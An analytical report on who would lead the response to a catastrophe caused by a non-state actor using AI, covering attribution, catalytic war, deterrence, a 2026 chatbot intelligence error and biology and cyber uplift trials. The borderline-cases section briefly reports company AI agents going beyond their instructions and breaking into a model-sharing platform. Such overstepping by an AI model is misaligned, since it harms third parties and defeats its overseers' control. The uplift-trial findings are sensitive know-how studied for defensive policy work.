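# Who would manage a catastrophe caused by a third party or non-state actor using advanced AI

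## What kind of catastrophe this is, and the terms needed to discuss it

It is far from clear who would lead the response if a criminal group, a terrorist cell or a lone individual used advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to cause mass harm. Such a catastrophe may fit neither the usual international crisis arrangements nor the usual domestic emergency plans. Most international arrangements are designed for crises caused by a state, whose leaders other governments can call. Domestic plans are usually designed for emergencies in a particular place, where local authorities respond first and ask for help when they run out of resources.

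Suppose electricity fails across several countries within a few hours, or hospitals on two continents start admitting patients with the same unfamiliar infection. The harm is still growing. No government admits causing it, and perhaps none did. Investigators find evidence that points to one country, but an attacker could have planted it. The president of the worst-hit state could call the suspected country's government, an ally, the United Nations, or the company whose AI model the attacker may have used. It is unclear whom the president should call first, or whether any of them would have the authority to act.

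### The actor and the tools

A non-state actor is a person or group that does not act for a government. *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004), which aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of such hands, similarly defines one as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State". The Council limited that definition to activities within the resolution's scope, but UN librarians also use it in the United Nations' thesaurus entry *Non-State Actors*, with cross-references to corporations, mercenaries, guerrillas and paramilitary forces. The term is broader than "terrorist", and the United Nations' *Frequently Asked Questions on Resolution 1540 (2004)* presents that breadth as a feature of the resolution. The broader term is also useful for AI, because a gang seeking ransom can cause the same blackout as a terrorist cell trying to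 kill many people.

A third party is a state or non-state actor, outside a given pair of rival states, whose act draws those two into a crisis. Zheng Lefeng, in a reply to Kyle Chan's lead essay in *AI risks from non-state actors* (2026), uses "third-party misuse" more narrowly, for misuse by non-state actors alone. This report keeps the wider sense because a small state that conceals its role can confuse two large states as thoroughly as a gang can. At worst, the third party sets off a war between the two states, known as a catalytic war.

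Whether the two rivals avoid that depends heavily on attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack and whether a state directed or sheltered them. Good evidence on the first question may leave the second open. An attacker can also stage a false flag, disguising the attack so that someone else appears responsible. Chan gives this possibility as a reason for an emergency line between Washington and Beijing. Qi Haotian, writing in the same collection, lists five sources of danger: the difficulty of attribution, the ability that AI adds to an actor's own skills, the speed and scale of automated harm, the combination of AI with sensitive fields such as biology, and weak cooperation between legal systems. Qi argues that systemic risk comes from combinations of these, not from any one alone. On that view, a more capable model is most dangerous where laboratories are poorly supervised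 and police forces do not share evidence.

Uplift is the increase in a person's power to do harm that AI provides, compared with the tools they already had. The models that matter most for uplift are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Chan noted in January 2026 that a few hundred dollars bought access to models that could reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. When a company runs such a model on its own computers, it can watch for misuse, close an account and answer a call from the police. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer cannot withdraw it and may not know who is using it. If an attacker uses an open-weight model, there may therefore be no company that responders can ask to shut it off.

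### How much harm makes a catastrophe

In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sort crises by how well a state can cope with them. An emergency needs local crisis management, and a disaster needs a regional effort. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response, and its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, with large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential risk threatens to overwhelm every state's ability to respond and to cause human extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

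This scale suits a question about leadership because each step corresponds to a level of government that has to act. It lets us define a catastrophe as harm too large for one country's ordinary emergency services to handle. The drawback is that nobody could predict from the size of an attack alone which step it would reach. The definition doesn't specify a death toll, so the same outbreak could be a disaster in a rich country with spare hospital beds and a catastrophe in a poor one. Bad management can also push an event up the scale.

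Other writers set thresholds, which differ widely. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets its threshold at death, injury or loss of property on the scale of a major natural disaster. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths as an example, alongside severe disruption of the global order. The highest threshold is in Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), which American experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts. It requires permanent harm to at least 20% of a nation's population, or the immediate loss of at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment. The footnote points to a book on American defence planning in the 1960s, which may explain why the figures resemble those for a nuclear war.

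In a country of 340 million people, 20% is 68 million. An AI-assisted epidemic that killed 100,000 people there would be a catastrophe by the natural-disaster standard and, very probably, on the CNAS scale, but it would fall far short of the population threshold in the glossary. Two officials on the telephone could both say "catastrophe" and mean events that differ in size by a factor of hundreds. The Americans and Chinese in the dialogue decided to write parallel glossaries because each side wanted to know precisely what the other meant.

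*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats existential catastrophe, the top level of the CNAS scale, as several possible outcomes, which differ in whether people survive, whether civilisation keeps its capacities and whether humans retain meaningful agency. On this account, permanent disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster. If so, emergency services might never have a specific event to respond to. If every state is overwhelmed, the question of who should lead has little practical importance. It matters most one level lower, where the harm exceeds ordinary means but governments still function.

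### Two jobs under similar names

Crisis management means the decisions governments make to stop an event from growing or turning into a conflict. Consequence management means limiting damage and restoring services once harm has occurred, whoever caused it. Diplomats, intelligence services, police and armed forces do most crisis management, while doctors, engineers and civil protection agencies do most consequence management.

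Official definitions of "crisis management" vary. CIPedia's *Crisis Management*, a page in an online glossary on protecting critical infrastructure, lists many national definitions beside NATO's. NATO uses the term for coordinated action to defuse a crisis, keep it from escalating into armed conflict and contain any hostilities that follow. In the U.S. Government's *Interagency Domestic Terrorism Concept of Operations Plan* (2001), the term mainly means law enforcement work, including surveillance, negotiation, forensics and making a device safe. Rwanda's 2015 plan for terrorist incidents uses it in the same police-centred sense. Two officials discussing "crisis management" may therefore have different tasks in mind, such as calling a rival government or catching the culprit.

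Definitions of consequence management differ on which causes it covers. CIPedia's *Consequence Management* includes a European Union definition that refers to security incidents, especially terrorist attacks, and a Canadian one that covers any emergency. The Canadian definition is more useful when the cause is unknown, because rescuers can treat the sick and repair a grid without knowing who did the damage. A government that wants to prevent retaliation against the wrong country, however, needs at least a provisional judgment about who was responsible.

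Under the American plan of 2001, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) led crisis management and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) led consequence management. The FBI also held the overall lead until the Attorney General transferred it to FEMA. Both jobs ran at once, often in the same place, and the planners expected friction because police would see a crime scene where others saw a hazardous spill or a disaster. They assumed that no single agency had both the authority and the expertise to act alone. The plan did not apply to terrorism abroad.

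President George W. Bush merged the two functions in the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003) and named the Secretary of Homeland Security as the principal federal official for domestic incidents. Richard Falkenrath (2005), in *Homeland Security and Consequence Management*, explained that the purpose was to let the government always give the same answer to the question "who's in charge?", although the Secretary would never formally be in charge of all the bodies involved. Under the directive, the Attorney General kept the lead in criminal investigation, the Secretary of Defense kept command of troops, and the Secretary of State coordinated international activity.

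Because coordinating a response is different from commanding it, a stricter term is needed. A lead authority is the body with the recognised right to direct a response and give instructions to others. By that definition, the Secretary of Homeland Security was a lead authority for only part of the response, even within one country and under a presidential directive. Time pressure makes the lack of a full lead authority worse. Falkenrath's rules, drawn from experience, include that first reports are usually inaccurate and that the public demands information faster than agencies can supply it. Leaders would have to speak, and perhaps accuse someone, when the evidence of who was responsible was weakest.

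### Sisson's four phases, and who can start a crisis

The dialogue behind the Brookings glossary also produced a four-phase model of an "AI-powered military crisis," which Melanie Sisson describes in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) as an interaction between states.

- **Initiation.** Something goes wrong in a military AI system, or a government uses one in a provocative or dangerous way. Sisson lists three technical sources: an error that engineers can identify, an error that they cannot, and natural distortion of a signal. The four government sources are the disruption or the destruction of some function, each of them either intentional or else accidental or unauthorised.
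- **Action.** Other states see only what the AI-enabled platform does.
- **Effect.** People die or suffer injury, or the action damages infrastructure, armed forces or the natural environment.
- **Response.** The harmed state limits the damage at home, engages the military that it identifies as its attacker, or retaliates. If it uses AI-enabled platforms to do so, those can fail or provoke in their turn, and the crisis can spiral.

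Every source on the list is a technical failure or a government's use of AI, so the list leaves out actors such as terrorist cells. The omission reflects the model's scope, since Sisson built it to help two governments decide which military uses of AI to regulate. Sisson presented it as a deliberate simplification to aid discussion and did not claim that it could predict events. Colin Kahl, an American participant in the same exchange, did raise malign non-state actors, as a matter for the two countries to work on in parallel. The dialogue returned to the subject in January 2026 with the essays by Chan, Qi and others.

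Sun Chenghao, replying to Sisson, proposed sorting risks by who or what initiates them: governmental decisions, "nonstate interventions" or inherent technical flaws. Sun did not develop the second category. In the model, a catastrophe of that kind would have much the same effects as the others and require much the same work to limit damage at home. Initiation would be quite different, because neither government would have a malfunction to find or an order to countermand, and the action might involve no military platform at all. The response phase would be a problem because the harmed state turns on the military it identifies as the attacker. Here the correct finding is that no military attacked, but a government under pressure may still blame one.

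Sun also wanted crisis channels, the standing lines and procedures governments use to contact each other quickly, to include technical means of telling a genuine system failure from a deliberate hostile act. If a non-state actor started the event, a government would have to use the channel to show that the event was neither its fault nor its decision, which is harder to prove.

### Borderline cases

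Qi warns against dividing state from non-state too simply. Models, data and cloud services cross borders, and private companies and individual developers often sit between state regulation and non-state use. Several kinds of event are borderline cases.

A group that a state tolerates is still a non-state actor, because it does not act for that government, so this report covers its attacks. Unlike with a fugitive cell, some government could arrest the attackers, so responders have an obvious government to call first. A group that a state funds but does not direct is also a non-state actor. If the state both funds and directs the group, the attack is the state's, although a lawyer might still argue from the phrase "lawful authority" in Resolution 1540 that a secretly hired gang remains a non-state actor. Responders cannot tell whether a state gave the orders until the attack has been attributed,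 so this report also covers the early response to attacks that may turn out to be a state's, but not the later confrontation between two known states.

A company is also a non-state actor, and its AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) may go beyond their instructions. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A catastrophe caused by such agents counts as one caused by a non-state actor even if nobody at the company intended it, because no government ordered it and the victims' governments would at first have the same trouble working out who was responsible. Once the company came forward, responders could contact it, and it might be able to stop the agents. If it could not, the case would become what Brookings defines as loss of control, in which humans are unable to direct or oversee an AI system.

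Whether this report covers an accident depends on whose AI failed. A malfunction in a government's own military AI fits Sisson's model, because that government can be contacted and can explain what happened. The report does cover accidents with a private laboratory's or company's AI, mainly because they may be indistinguishable from attacks for days. The American planners of 2001 warned that responders might not recognise a chemical or biological attack until several people had fallen ill, and the same delay would apply to an accidental release. The organisation responsible could end the uncertainty sooner by admitting what had happened, but fear of prosecution and lawsuits would give it a reason to wait.

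## The argument that nobody would be in charge, and the risk of a war started by a third party

The case for thinking that nobody would be in charge of such a catastrophe has four premises:

1. Small groups can now cause very large harm.
2. Governments built their crisis channels for dealing with rival states.
3. No body has authority over a cross-border AI incident as such.
4. Mistaken attribution can turn the event into a conflict between states.

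The premises about channels and authority imply a gap in leadership. How likely governments are to face that gap depends on what small groups can do, and the risk of blaming the wrong party makes it worse than the confusion after an ordinary disaster. Someone could consistently accept that the gap exists and still think it hardly matters, for instance because they believe criminal gangs will never be capable enough to cause such a catastrophe.

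### How well the premises hold up

The claim about small groups is the most contested, mainly because of the word "now". How much harm a few people can do with AI depends on uplift, which researchers have measured in controlled tests. Even James Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy who worries about third parties, wrote in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the West Point military academy, that a cyberattack on a nuclear power's early-warning satellites would probably be beyond opportunistic and less sophisticated groups. He expected AI to lower that threshold but did not say when. A group might also be able to trick two well-armed states into fighting. Their weapons would then do the damage, and the group would need skill at deception more than at biology or engineering.

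History supports the claim that governments built crisis channels for rival states. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) attributes the successful handling of Cold War crises to bilateral channels developed over decades, decisions that took hours rather than seconds, nuclear red lines that both sides recognised, and some slack between great powers and their proxies. These worked because each government knew whom it was dealing with. But two leaders can also use a line meant for missile scares to talk about a criminal gang, even if the caller would struggle to prove that the gang acted alone. However, a hotline between Washington and Beijing would do little for Brazil's government if Brazil were the worst-hit country.

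The claim about authority depends on the words "as such". International health and police bodies have mandates that cover parts of an AI incident, such as the outbreak or the crime, but none has the recognised right to direct the whole response. But the same is true of most cross-border disasters, and countries usually cope with them, so a defender of the argument has to explain why an AI incident needs more unified direction than a flood.

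One reason is that the parts of the response can interfere with each other. Engineers who wipe infected computers to get a hospital running again may destroy the only evidence that could clear a government suspected of the attack. Another reason is that stopping the attack at its source may require a company in a different country to switch off a service that thousands of banks and clinics also depend on. It is unclear who would decide whether that was worth it.

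The 2019 crisis between India and Pakistan is an uncomfortable precedent for the risk of mistaken attribution. Johnson's essay describes how cross-border terrorism, a territorial dispute and a feverish social media environment brought the two nuclear-armed states dangerously close to catastrophe. India held Pakistan responsible for an attack by a militant group, so the dispute was about how far a state was answerable for a group's actions, which forensic evidence often cannot settle.

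### Objections to the argument

Many emergency planners would reply that the cause makes little difference to most of the work, because responders can manage the consequences before anyone has identified the culprit. People who already have jobs, equipment and a chain of command would save most of the lives that could be saved in the first days. If an attacker released a pathogen once and did nothing more, the response would be much like that to any other epidemic, with a criminal investigation alongside it.

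This objection seems right to me about consequence management, and it weakens the argument considerably. It applies less well when the cause is still active. Unlike a flood, an attacker with capable AI agents might break into the same grid again the day after engineers repair it. Ending the harm would then require finding the attacker or cutting off the attacker's access to the AI tools, which emergency services cannot do alone. They also cannot prevent retaliation against the wrong country.

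Another objection is that groups capable of mass harm usually have a state behind them. If so, there would be a government to call, and the old channels would work reasonably well. Johnson's doubts about unsophisticated groups support this objection, and in one of his own scenarios the hackers work for a state. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* adds that the distance between a patron and its proxy has helped keep conflicts from escalating, because the patron can deny involvement and a rival that does not want a war can choose to accept the denial.

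Sophisticated attacks may not remain mostly state-backed. A group needs a sponsor partly for expertise and equipment, and AI may replace some of the expertise. Presuming that a state is involved could also be dangerous when no state is. Suppose nine out of ten attacks of a certain sophistication have a state behind them. An investigator who knows this will sensibly start by looking for a state. In the tenth case, the investigator would be looking towards an innocent government, and a careful attacker could leave evidence that fits the expectation.

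The objection from power politics is harder to answer. The United States and China have satellites, large intelligence services and legal power over many of the companies that build frontier models. In a catastrophe they would probably act first and seek a mandate later, if at all. Smaller countries might be glad of the help. On this view, the lack of a formal lead authority is only a legal concern, because governments would follow whoever had the information and the means to act.

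I think this makes it unlikely that nobody would lead, but it doesn't mean that anyone would lead the whole response. Others would accept a great power's leadership only if they believed it had not caused the event. If the evidence pointed to China, few in Washington would accept a Chinese investigation, and few in Beijing would accept an American one if it pointed to the United States. Each power might then lead its own response, with its own theory of who was guilty and its own instructions to companies and allies. Two confident leaders who disagree could be more dangerous than a slow committee. The argument is therefore stronger if its conclusion is that no leader would have everyone's trust, rather than that nobody would be in charge.

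### Catalytic war in the Cold War

The worst result of that distrust would be a catalytic war. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst starts a reaction and is left unchanged. According to Johnson's essay, the main fear during the Cold War was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a major exchange between the United States and the Soviet Union and escape harm itself.

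Many strategists considered the idea unworkable. The third party would have needed a nuclear weapon, which a terrorist group was very unlikely to get, and would have had to use it without being identified. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that a nuclear attacker would probably be discovered through launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics (tracing a bomb from its physical remains). A superpower that wanted to start a nuclear war would also be unlikely to begin with one bomb, so a single explosion would have made the victim doubt that the other superpower was responsible. And a small country whose plot was discovered would have faced two furious superpowers.

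No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened, but *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* gives a reason to be cautious about concluding that the sceptics were right. Its model separates the pressures that escalate a crisis from the rate at which governments calm it down, so a peaceful outcome can mean either that the pressures were weak or that they were strong and leaders managed them well. In the second case, the good record depended on conditions such as slow decisions and familiar opponents, which may not last.

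*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) describes a third party that sees tension rising between two of its nuclear-armed adversaries and starts a crisis in the hope that they will fight each other. It also suggests that catalytic escalation could begin with conventional forces. This widens the danger considerably, because the third party would not need to imitate a nuclear attack. It could instead cause a clash between ships or aircraft that the two governments would then escalate.

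### Johnson's case that digital tools change this

Johnson (2021) revived the idea in *'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, published in *The Journal of Strategic Studies*. He mainly argues that setting off a reaction between nuclear powers is fast becoming a more accessible alternative to acquiring a nuclear weapon or building a "dirty bomb". The third party would only have to corrupt the information that people with weapons rely on. This addresses the Cold War sceptics' strongest point, that a bomb is difficult to get.

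The chain of events starts with deception. In a fictional scenario in Johnson's essay, a non-state actor runs a cyber operation against two rival states at once, using manipulated data, spoofed signals or a flood of social media posts. Each state blames the other. Johnson calls this a "double-sided catalytic attack". In another scenario, a third party spreads false satellite images and location data that seem to show one country moving its mobile missile launchers. Johnson assumes in both cases that tension is already high, which matters because leaders in a crisis tend to expect the worst of each other and may not insist on strong evidence.

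In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with a nuclear attack. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, responded by warning on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Israel's defence ministry then said that the report was fictitious, and the matter ended there. The hoax did not require AI, and as far as anyone knows, neither country moved any missiles in response.

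Deception can fail in several ways. Large states have their own satellites and informants, so they could check forged pictures of missile launchers against their own intelligence. Johnson accepts that automated detection might expose a forgery or its source before it did severe damage. An attacker who wants to fool two governments also needs evidence that is consistent in each capital, and one mistake may reveal the plot.

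If the deception holds, the next step depends on officials having little time. Some nuclear forces operate on "launch on warning", which means they fire when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. Johnson argues that modern command systems add to the pressure because they produce more data than officials can check. Tired people under stress fall back on quick, intuitive judgments. They may also show automation bias, an excessive trust in a machine's output, and so overlook both false alarms and real ones. A review for the Arms Control Association, an American group that promotes arms agreements, quotes him as expecting faster systems to "reduce the scope for de-escalating situations".

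I find this the weakest step in the argument. Leaders face real pressure to act quickly when missiles seem to be on their way, but much less during a blackout or an epidemic, because no military deadline forces them to respond within minutes. A country whose submarines could survive a first strike can wait even longer, although Johnson warns that malware might reach submarines during construction or maintenance. AI could also help. Johnson reports that several experts expect it to reduce information overload and give commanders a clearer picture. In a non-state attack, much of the pressure to act quickly would probably come from the public and domestic rivals, and leaders have more freedom to resist that.

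The last step is retaliation. The deceived state strikes its rival first because it believes it is about to be attacked. The rival, which has done nothing, sees the strike as unprovoked and hits back. Each side now has real dead to avenge, so the war no longer depends on the original lie, and exposing the third party might not stop the fighting.

Before the first strike, the accused government can still try to convince the other that it is innocent, and Johnson mentions backchannels and formal diplomacy as ways to do so. The deceived state might also choose a limited response, such as sanctions or a cyber operation, which would leave time to discover the truth. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* judges that AI-enabled conflict among smaller powers and proxies is "somewhat likely" to raise the probability of a great-power war. It leaves some serious counterarguments unresolved, including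 that high-pressure crises were calmed during the Cold War and that AI may help crisis management as much as it harms it.

A fragile chain can still be a cause for concern, as an example with made-up odds shows. Suppose that each of the three steps works one time in five, given that the step before it worked. A single attempt then has a 1 in 125 (0.8%) chance of leading to war. If deception takes few resources, there may be many attempts, and with a hundred independent ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 55%. Real attempts would not be independent, because governments learn from hoaxes, and the true odds at each step could be far lower than one in five. But the resources an attempt requires matter as much as its odds, and Johnson's case is most persuasive on resources.

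His scenarios are fictional, as he says, and in his real examples the chain of events stopped early. They show that a catalytic war is possible without a stolen bomb, but I know of no good way to estimate how probable one is.

### Why threats may not stop the third party

States usually try to prevent attacks by deterrence, which means threatening a punishment that outweighs what the attacker hopes to gain. In simple terms, an attacker holds back when *p* × *C* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance of being caught and punished, *C* is the harm the punishment would do, and *B* is the expected benefit. Nuclear deterrence between states works, when it does, because each side knows where the other's cities are, which makes both *p* and *C* very large.

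A terrorist cell has no cities or other territory to bomb, no economy to sanction and perhaps no known location. If its members also expect or want to die, then *C* is close to zero and a bigger threat makes almost no difference. Johnson's essay raises the possibility of attackers with an apocalyptic worldview, who might even count a nuclear war as part of the benefit.

AI could also reduce *p*. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* warns that it might produce kinds of weapons that are very hard to trace, and that an aggressor who does not expect to be caught is not deterred. A catalytic attack is an extreme case. It works only if nobody identifies the attacker in time, and if it works, the states that might have punished the attacker are fighting each other.

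Some non-state actors can be deterred. Members of a ransomware gang want to live and spend their money, and they have homes and bank accounts that police can find. Suppliers, financiers and host governments also have something to lose. Governments can also reduce *B* by making attacks more likely to fail, which makes them less attractive even to someone who doesn't mind dying. But if a government has promised to punish any state that shelters attackers, a third party who wants a war knows to stage a false-flag attack and plant evidence that a state sheltered the attackers.

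### The Chinese ship in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. The military planned to intercept the ship. The claim was false and had come from a chatbot. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September.

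Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, writes that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked the chatbot about intelligence connected with the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and was wrong about what the ship carried. With more help from AI, the analyst wrote up the answer in the usual format for intelligence reports, which apparently made the claim look like ordinary, finished work. Military aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, the ship continued its voyage.

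CNN relied on four people familiar with the episode, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN could not determine what the ship was really carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, as Feng (2026) noted in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, published in China's state-run *Global Times*. One source said that the report "almost started a war". The Maritime Executive thought a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident and could have led to a wider conflict in the wrong circumstances. This more restrained assessment fits the known facts better, since nobody can say how Beijing would have reacted.

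The episode is indirect evidence about attribution. There had been no attack, and so no attacker to identify. The analyst was wrong about what a ship contained, not about who caused a blackout, and no third party had planted anything. Governments would also normally want more than one analyst's word before blaming another state for a catastrophe.

The case is still relevant because it shows how a false statement can lead armed men to prepare to act on it. Johnson's chain of events begins with a deceiver, but this one began with an honest mistake. An attacker who could corrupt the material that such a chatbot reads might get a similar result on purpose, without deceiving the analyst directly. A report that named a government as guilty could reach commanders in the same reassuring format.

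The reviewers caught the error, which supports the view that human checks can break the chain. Circumstances helped them, because a cargo ship is slow and a boarding takes time to prepare. One success is little evidence of how often such checks work. CNN's sources said that comparable mistakes had happened before and that the US military had no common standard for catching them.

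## Controlled tests of what AI adds to a small group's abilities

A small group that wants to cause mass harm directly, rather than by tricking two states into fighting, needs technical skill. Researchers have tried to measure how much of that skill AI can supply, mainly through uplift studies. In an uplift study, researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups and give both the same task, a harmless stand-in for part of an attack, such as growing an innocuous virus or breaking into a practice network. One group can use AI models, while the control group has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Because the groups are random, access to AI probably explains any difference in success that is too large to be luck.

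A large difference between the groups doesn't necessarily mean a large danger. If 2% succeed with AI and 0.5% without it, the uplift is fourfold, but almost everyone still fails. Conversely, the uplift is zero if 60% of both groups succeed, even though many people can clearly do the task.

### The largest laboratory trial

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The 153 volunteers were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). They could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Seventy-seven of them could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. The other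 76 could use the internet, with AI tools blocked.

Together, the five tasks simulated building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Staff taught the volunteers safety but not technique, and the volunteers had to work out which materials they needed. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

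Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI doing anything from cutting novices' success rate to about a quarter to multiplying it by about two and a half.

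Other results leaned towards the AI group. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the control group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant (P = 0.025). People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. One favourable result among several tasks is weak evidence, because making more comparisons makes it likelier that one will look good by chance. But the AI group also had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the team tracked, so the pattern was fairly consistent.

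After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that people with AI succeeded at a typical task 1.42 times as often as the control group (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. On this estimate, AI probably gives a modest benefit and is unlikely to give a very large one.

The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it was too small to show that there was none. Its planners had expected about 19% of the control group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Fewer did, so a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

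The volunteers' habits help explain the modest effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. Four in ten people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph for a model to examine. Those who used AI most did no better at cell culture than those who used it least, and the AI group's confidence that it was useful fell between the second week and the eighth.

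### What the trial means now that models are stronger

One possible explanation for the result was that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire only by doing. If so, better models would change little. The other was that the models of mid-2025 gave poor advice, in which case the result would soon be out of date.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) examined the trial's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. They looked at the DNA assembly task, which begins with choosing materials and a method, a step that can be done entirely at a computer. The trial's original records showed that 56 people in the AI group requested the right materials but only 12 succeeded, which seemed to suggest that poor laboratory technique was the problem. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that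 could have worked. The success rate among those 29 was 41%, about twice the 21% calculated from the original records.

That 41% is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, bad advice clearly caused some of the failures. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models made several serious mistakes that 2026 models no longer make, and that the older models did much worse on badly written questions. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard, since the simplest routes to misuse need only basic skills. Both analyses involve SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks.

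Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial at a similar size with 2026 models. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to cite the 2025 result as evidence that current AI does not help novices. The trial remains good evidence that a model's high scores on biology questions do not necessarily lead to success in the lab. It also gives later researchers a baseline, because nine of 153 beginners completed the core tasks without technical instruction.

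### Tests on paper, and where developers draw the line

Results are very different for tasks done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models they used were of about the same generation as those in the laboratory trial. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

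The models often scored higher alone than novices did with their help, because the novices asked the wrong questions or overruled correct answers. This limit remains in laboratory work, which someone still has to do by hand, but it matters less for any task that a model can carry out by itself.

Planning studies have also shown larger effects as models improved. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares earlier trials on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. An OpenAI trial with 100 people and GPT-4 found at most a mild benefit that was not statistically significant. A later trial found an uplift of 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4. Because the tasks and scoring differed, these figures suggest that uplift is growing but don't show how fast.

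In a more recent trial, the AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with the Chinese model Kimi K3 by asking a few novices to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) states that neither model offers material uplift to novices. But the sample was small, and one outlier heavily affected the result, which was not statistically significant, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Comparing one model with another also cannot show how much either helps novices beyond what a search engine would.

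Developers use such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). In its *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), the company treated that model as having reached CB-1. CB-1 probably matters more for a small group, since copying a known weapon should take less expertise than inventing one.

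Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, described the judgment about the CB-2 threshold as much less clear than before. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, revised the threshold. In November, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes some of the evidence for the November decision. Expert teams used the model on demanding projects, one of them involving viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. For work done with Opus 5.5, the equivalent estimate was 8.4 days. Yet no team's report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still showed poor judgment about which ideas were new and which details mattered. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews each of these documents,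 agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He also doubted that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump.

That criticism seems fair. The graders estimated the 15 days instead of measuring a difference from a control group, and the company that sells the model decides what counts as crossing the threshold. A government could reasonably treat "below CB-2" as an informed opinion, but not as a guarantee.

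The tests also differ from ordinary use in their safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cyber safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos. The volunteers in the 2025 laboratory trial faced no such safeguards. An attacker might not face any either if an open-weight model were capable enough, because users can remove its safeguards.

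### Computer attacks

A model can do much more of a cyberattack by itself, since it all happens on computers. Even so, the largest trial with human participants found that AI helped little. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran the trial at RAND, an American research organisation, for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people of varying skill, half of them using AI, attempted three simulated attacks from beginning to end.

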